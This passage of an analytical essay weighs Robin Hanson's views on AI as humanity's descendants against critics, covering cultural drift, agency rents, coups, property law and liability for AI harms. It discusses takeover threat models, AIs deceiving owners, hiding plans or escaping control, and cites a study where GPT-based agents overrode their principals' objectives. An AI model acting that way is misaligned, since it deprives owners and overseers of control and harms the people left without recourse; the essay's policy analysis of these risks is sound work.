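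Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what later generations value, and he thinks people who work on alignment should too. He argues that choosing to create one possible person instead of another does not brainwash the one who is never created. He says current AI training is harder to defend this way because it does not create a mind from scratch.

A commenter on the essay thought Carlsmith had overlooked part of what Hanson means by othering, which is that worriers often treat AIs as a natural coalition against humans. Smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined together, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. An AI that planned a violent takeover would have to tell other AIs, and any of them might expose it. Another commenter replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned, and that if they aren't, they could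 be just as bad for humans without forming a single coalition. The first commenter's point is a good reason not to treat a million AIs as one agent, but it is weaker if the AIs are copies of one model with the same flaw.

### What would have to survive

Thirteen days after Carlsmith's essay, Alexander published *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He was answering Larry Page, the Google cofounder who had called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and the effective accelerationists, who want AI to progress as fast as possible and say they have no attachment to biological humans. He does not name Hanson, but his essay is also an answer to the claim that we should accept AIs as our descendants.

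Alexander accepts that claim for some AIs. In his optimistic story, AIs have recognizable hopes and dreams, live peacefully with humans for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about politics and remember their makers fondly. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everyone and erases all record of them. He expects something in between by default, and names several factors that would determine how bad it would be.

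Alexander first asks whether AI successors would be conscious. We would be lucky if every mind that can outcompete us were also conscious, because consciousness might come with only a few of the useful ways to process information. Its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a chatbot already run at once, and a society of them might be more like a hive than a nation. He is unsure whether art, philosophy and curiosity would last. Any goal gives an AI a reason to study physics, but music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and ruthless optimization could remove it.

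He is more confident that people will not escape the problem by merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. Now the human adds nothing. He expects the same to be true of thinking in general by the time anyone can rewire a whole brain to merge it with AI.

Even if AIs had all these qualities, Alexander would not let them take over by force. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens may be conscious individuals more advanced than we are, but he bets that even Page would side with the humans. He compares humans who resist the aliens to Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out, and says nobody would call that racism. In his view, the right to life, liberty and property doesn't depend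 on who is superior.

Hanson does not dispute that last point, since he wants humans to keep their lives and property. They differ more over consciousness. In the Quillette essay, Hanson declined to speculate about when AIs might become conscious, because it would not much affect his analysis. Leaving the question out is reasonable in an economist's forecast of wages and ownership, but it is a serious omission in a case for accepting AIs as descendants, because a future without conscious minds could have a huge economy and nobody to enjoy it. Ems, which copy human brains, avoid much of this difficulty, but the AIs that companies have built are not ems.

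Alexander has no general objection to a future run by machines. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the writer Jack Despain Zhou criticizes a later essay by Alexander. By Zhou's account, Alexander says in it that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, we should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Alexander judges such a future by whether the AI is good, and he wrote in 2024 that the kind he would trust won't appear by default.

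### Cultural drift

Hanson has grown gloomy about human culture in recent years. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a post on the blog Nothing Human, describes how his writing became darker after years of great optimism, and quotes him as saying that he will stay loyal to his loved ones but cannot stay loyal to his culture.

Hanson's theory concerns norms, status markers and other things that the members of a society have to share. It is hard to try out a new norm alone, as one could a new tool, so harmful norms disappear mainly when whole cultures fail and others replace them. Hanson argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that, compared with a few centuries ago, the world has less cultural variety and much weaker selection among cultures, while each culture changes faster from within. Norms may therefore be drifting away from what helps a society survive. He sees falling fertility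 as one result, and predicts that it will soon shrink the population and halt innovation. He estimates that only a little more than half a century's worth of progress, at past rates, remains before then.

Human-level AI or ems might arrive first and solve the population problem, but Hanson asks whether their cultures would drift too. He sees no reason to think they would change less from within, and their variety could rise or fall. But selection would be much stronger. As in *The Age of Em*, wages would fall to subsistence, so badly adapted cultures could again succumb to poverty and war. If fear of misalignment led humans to keep tight control of digital minds, these minds could not form cultures of their own, and the drift would continue. Hanson considers this a neglected downside of AI safety. He would let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs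 without them, even if the change happened sooner.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* Hanson hopes that capitalism will select among AI cultures, because people seem more willing to let it govern AIs than more of human life. Too much love for AIs could block this by giving them the protections humans have, and so could too much hatred, if it led to laws that tied AIs to human culture. One reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader also complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several things, including a culture's power to spread, the number of children its members have, and the profit an AI earns for its owner.

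Hanson has not softened his views on AI as descendants. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the day it came out. He paraphrases them as arguing that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. He objects that such reasoning would condemn any descendants whose world changes, which is the point of his title. On 25 September 2026 he returned to his old charge in a post, "Don't Other AIs," which began with an AI model's summary of how humans usually other one another. It drew 70 comments, more than twice as many as any other post he published between then and late October.

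Hanson worries about drift in human values but is calm about AI values. These views are consistent because he objects to untested changes in values, not to strange values as such. When he discussed worthy successors to humanity with Daniel Faggella in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, his criterion was that a successor be adaptive. He expects competition to test the values of AIs more harshly than it now tests ours.

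But this position weakens Hanson's earlier case. In 2023, he warned against stopping change partly because long-term change seemed to have been good on the whole. He now thinks some of the most important changes of modern times are harmful and that people failed to notice. People who are cautious about AI make a similar argument. Falling fertility also supports the argument he was reviewing in 2025, since evolution shaped humans to reproduce, and in new circumstances many choose not to.

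Hanson also wants to steer what people value. In *The End of Culture* he proposes using markets to estimate the future adaptive success of small groups, and rewarding leaders when the estimates rise and dismissing them when they fall. A full solution, he says, would require people to value adaptation more. So he cannot consistently object to all attempts to shape the values of later generations. He disagrees with alignment researchers about which values to encourage, and favors those that survive competition.

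A culture can survive competition without being good for humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed humans to take part. As AI replaces people in making culture and even in companionship, that dependence weakens, without any sudden takeover or plot among the AIs. Low fertility shows that a culture can be unhealthy even when humans take part in it. But an AI culture could flourish with no people at all, which no human culture can do. If competition among AIs determines which cultures survive, as Hanson hopes, people will have to rely on their property and legal protections.

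## Whether owners, competition and law would keep AI in check

Hanson expects property and law to protect people from AI because they already protect people from organizations far more capable than any individual. A large company can outthink any one customer on marketing and product design, and companies use this advantage to sell people bad products and bad jobs. He calls firms and governments superintelligent in this sense. He argues that most people do well anyway because they can choose among employers, landlords and sellers, and because each army has to take all the others into account.

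### Firms, managers and tests

Owners do not fully control their own organizations. Executives know and do things that shareholders can't see, and some use this to enrich themselves. Economists call these gains agency rents, where an agent is anyone paid to act for someone else. In March 2023 Hanson wrote that these rents might double or quadruple once AIs run the ventures that humans own, and that this would be tolerable. Suppose managers now take 5 percent of what owners would otherwise receive, and AIs would take 20 percent. The owners' share would fall from 95 to 80 percent, a loss of about a sixth. In an economy that doubles every four months, growth would make up that loss in about a month.

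Hanson also thinks that losing control of an AI altogether would be a familiar and mostly local problem. In a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, he imagined an AI that schedules rides for a taxi company. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole company and ignored its investors could do substantial damage before they cut off its supplies. But he argued that managers sometimes seize companies today, and officers seize armies, usually with little danger to outsiders. He would rely on the owner's liability insurance where outsiders could get hurt, as with cars and planes. His argument is more convincing for taxi companies than for armies. A coup in a country with nuclear weapons would alarm its neighbors, and no insurer could cover the possible losses.

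Shapira accepted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that large organizations are somewhat superintelligent, but he expects AIs to be much more so. In the 2024 debate he added that a company trying to overthrow a government would have only its employees' brains to work with, while a superintelligent AI could copy itself a billion times. Intelligence aside, a company's employees help keep it in check because they can refuse an illegal order, resign or talk to a reporter, and copies of an AI might not do the same.

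The economist's version of this dispute began in 2019 with Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress but still fears a catastrophe. He argued that AIs will become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, while people get less of what they actually want. Police systems, for example, might reduce complaints and give citizens a false sense of security. Some systems might also learn to seek influence for its own sake, and so many might eventually fail at once that humans could not recover.

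Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit the large literature on agency. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when results are noisy and when agents can easily coordinate, but have not found that smarter agents are worse. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents those agents earn are still modest. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would be worse off with more capable ones.

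Christiano answered in the comments that in these models the employer is perfectly rational too. He thought most economists would treat a gap in intelligence like a gap in information, which does make agents harder to manage. He added that the young monarch would also suffer when a neighboring king hired smarter advisers, because competing would mean handing over more and more decisions. Stuart Armstrong also replied to Hanson, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, objecting that the literature assumes enforceable contracts, which powerful AIs might undermine. Edward V is an awkward case for Hanson. He became king of England at twelve, in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne as Richard III.

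Hanson said that if agents create large agency problems by being smarter than their employers, someone should produce a model that shows it. The models he knew of with less rational employers did not show huge added rents. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says economics predicts disaster. But a model in which the agent can at most shirk or overcharge cannot show how often an agent would seize the whole enterprise. Hanson's estimate that rents might double or quadruple also assumes that owners keep their property.

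Hanson also expects owners to find problems early. In his Quillette essay, he wrote that AI companies test their systems in detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage. One commenter under Shapira's post replied that companies do not test most software robustly, outside a few fields such as chip design, medicine and aerospace. Hanson answered that nearly every business tracks its revenue closely, so a firm losing customers would quickly investigate. The commenter objected that firms often cannot tell which flaw cost them a sale, that customers find it hard to switch, and that a misaligned superintelligence would be unlikely to drive customers away before its takeover had succeeded.

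Another commenter gave two examples of software flaws that lasted for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that much of the internet used, went unnoticed for about two years. Large companies depended on the library, but only one or two people maintained it. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool, lasted about seven years and through 14 versions. Falling revenue would alert a company to a taxi scheduler that strands passengers, but not to a flaw that customers can't notice, such as deliberate deception by an AI.

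### Coups without foom

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who wrote the scenario "What 2026 Looks Like," argued in a LessWrong comment on Hanson's 2022 post that AIs could stage a coup even if progress were smooth. Hanson's argument depends on AIs holding one another in check. Kokotajlo pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly and still divided much of the world among themselves. A Native American who expected to benefit from the laws that kept peace among Europeans would have been disastrously wrong. AIs might similarly compete fiercely but leave humans out of any deal they reached, since humans would become less useful as allies every year.

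Hanson could believe that AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally unite against humans. When Kokotajlo compared humans to horses, Hanson replied that horses did not build humans, nor did each human start out working for a particular horse.

Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island, Atlantis, which Europeans discover in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, so Europeans can enter only with permission. The islanders hire them as servants and craftsmen but forbid themselves to learn European ideas, a rule that stands for humans' inability to keep up with AIs. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and do nearly all the managing and research. Every step is gradual and on the islanders' terms, yet Kokotajlo thinks they should have expected to lose the island long before then.

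The story shows that a gradual start in a subordinate role is weak protection. But its Europeans arrive with loyalties and interests of their own, and whether AIs would have these is the point in dispute. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, but only if they use it to solve alignment or limit what AIs can do. So he and Hanson disagree less about speed than about whether ordinary commercial training produces AIs that stay loyal to separate owners.

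### Law instead of shared values

Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AIs will value. In "Prefer Law to Values," he argued that people who had to leave their country would look for a new one where they could prosper without fearing for their lives or property, rather than survey its residents' values. For the same reason, he thought people should want AIs to be capable, law-abiding partners while AIs are roughly as able as humans. Once AIs are far more able, humans would be like retirees abroad, who have little to sell and need neighbors who respect their savings. Hanson thought people could then live comfortably on their investments if AIs used the same law among themselves as with humans.

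One reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, accepts this for differences of taste, since most people hardly care whether a stranger likes croquet. But it argues that an AI that wanted humans to have good lives would be worth far more to them than a trading partner, just as a person would gain far more if the whole world economy wished above all to please them than they do by trading with it. Hanson could agree and still think that law is easier to arrange.

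Enforcement is the harder problem. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research, considers a world around 2100 in which AIs do basically all the work and humans live on income from land and companies. AIs would then also be the police, judges and soldiers, so human property would last only as long as AIs chose to defend it.

Hanson's best answer is in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which he wrote the day after his post on law. Working people today could band together, kill all the retirees and take their savings. He gives several reasons why they don't:

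- Organizing such a theft is expensive, so the victims must have a lot to take.
- The first theft makes the next one easier to organize, so everyone who joins has to fear being a later victim.
- Victims who live and work among everyone else hear of the plan early, and they can retaliate or suggest another target.
- Their friends, customers and business partners lose by it too.

Hanson concluded that society should let AIs work, lend and trade through the same institutions as humans. In the Quillette essay he also warned against enslaving AIs that might resent it. He argued that leaving AIs free would cost their owners little, because AI wages would stay near subsistence, as with ems. In a related proposal, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that AIs with the right to make contracts, hold property and sue would be less likely to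 attack humanity.

The comparison with retirees leaves out an important reason they are safe, which is that workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. No AI expects to become human, but an AI might expect a newer model to make it obsolete. If it had savings, it would want a rule that protects obsolete owners, and that rule could protect humans too. This seems the most promising form of Hanson's answer, though it requires AIs that own things and plan far ahead.

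Hanson's argument also requires that AIs cannot easily make an exception for humans. Members of a coalition have less fear of being the next victims when the current victims are plainly different from all of them, and Hanson himself observed that violence is more common between separated groups. Shapira raised the case of his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson replied that anyone moving to a country for good has to judge how its law might change, and that shared institutions make such a change less likely. Shapira later wrote that AI society would be the whole world, so people who misjudged it would have nowhere else to go.

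Humans could also lose their position lawfully. Kulveit and colleagues say that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. Their argument about human participation, described in the previous section, also applies to property law. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep many of them content. But a government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines could lawfully change the rules on taxes or inheritance at its citizens' expense.

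*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. People who see their influence shrinking might interrupt that progress, but they would have to do so while governments still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this loss of power would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

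Hanson is less troubled by a gradual loss of influence. He accepts that AIs may come to own a growing share of wealth and that humans may no longer be at the center of civilization. When Christiano argued that humans could lose their influence over space even while growing richer, Hanson replied that people will define property rights there once they are useful. He worries more that people who own nothing could starve if AI suddenly takes most jobs. He proposes insuring them with policies that pay out only in that event, from a worldwide portfolio of the assets AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land. A global portfolio would help people in countries with few AI companies to tax. But someone would have to buy the policies beforehand, and courts would still have to enforce them after the jobs were gone.

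### Liability and insurance

Hanson has a more detailed proposal for AIs that harm outsiders. In *Foom Liability* he looked for a policy that would help a lot if the risk of foom is high and impose little burden if it is low. Nobody can sue after human extinction, but he expects many near misses for every scenario that extreme. In a near miss, an AI tries to hide its plans or escape its owners' control and fails. Heavy penalties for near misses would give companies a reason to prevent the worst case as well.

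He would make the liability strict, as many courts do for dynamite and pet tigers, so that a victim need not prove carelessness. Companies would have to carry insurance, because the damages could exceed everything they own. The amount owed would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a number above one, and N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

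Suppose H and M are both $10 million and F is 2. The company would owe $40 million if one condition contributed to the harm and $5.12 billion if all eight did. Hanson would give victims little more than their losses and spread the rest widely. Yudkowsky said of the plan, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." The law professor Gabriel Weil would similarly change the law so that people can sue AI companies over nearly catastrophic disasters. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) compares his idea with Hanson's.

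Lawmakers have been slow to move in this direction. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's S.B. 53 requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards but, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, does not focus on liability for harm. Insurers are also pulling back from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS regards this as a loss for safety because companies adopt better practices to get lower premiums. It is also a practical problem for Hanson, because a law requiring insurance that nobody will sell becomes a ban, the sort of policy he wanted to avoid.

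### The case for waiting

Hanson believes that people usually solve problems with a technology once they have working versions to study. In March 2023 he wrote that nobody in the year 1500 could have done much to control the organizations and weapons of the twentieth century. He had told AI Impacts in 2019 that founding a field of research on nuclear war in the year 1000 would have been silly. In his view, money saved now can grow and pay for more research later. He also feared that after years of early warnings, the public would ignore the subject when it became urgent.

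Shapira agreed that control is complicated and that it was for people in 1500 too. But he said they did not face something more intelligent than a large team of geniuses thinking at a hundred times human speed. They did not expect to go extinct if they failed to control such a thing, and they did not expect it to arrive within a decade or two.

Hanson disputes all three of these additions, so the list mostly shows where the two men differ. On timing, though, events have favored Shapira. Hanson's case for waiting was strongest when human-level AI seemed at least a century away and researchers had only abstract descriptions to work from. Companies now run agents whose failures researchers can observe, so by Hanson's own rule, serious work on controlling them is now justified. The rule still counts against detailed plans for systems that nobody can yet describe. Shapira worries that the last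 system people can safely study will differ too much from the first one they can't control.

### When a test goes wrong

Researchers have studied some failures of this kind in simple settings. *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson 2023), which a commenter cited under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, tested agents built on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In an online shopping task, both overrode the objectives of the person they were working for. Such tests cost little and harm nobody, which suits Hanson's approach.

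Tests of more dangerous abilities could go worse. Suppose a company tests how well its AI agents can hack, and a mistake in the setup lets them break into another firm's computers. No customer would notice, so the company would see no drop in revenue to warn it. The test itself would have harmed an outsider, although Hanson wrote that the harm from alignment mistakes falls mostly on AI companies and their customers.

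Hanson's liability rule would make a company pay for harm its AI causes, and the prospect of paying would make other companies more careful. But this works only if courts and plaintiffs survive the first serious failures. A company might also respond to liability by keeping a risky model for internal use, where the model's misbehavior would not drive customers away.
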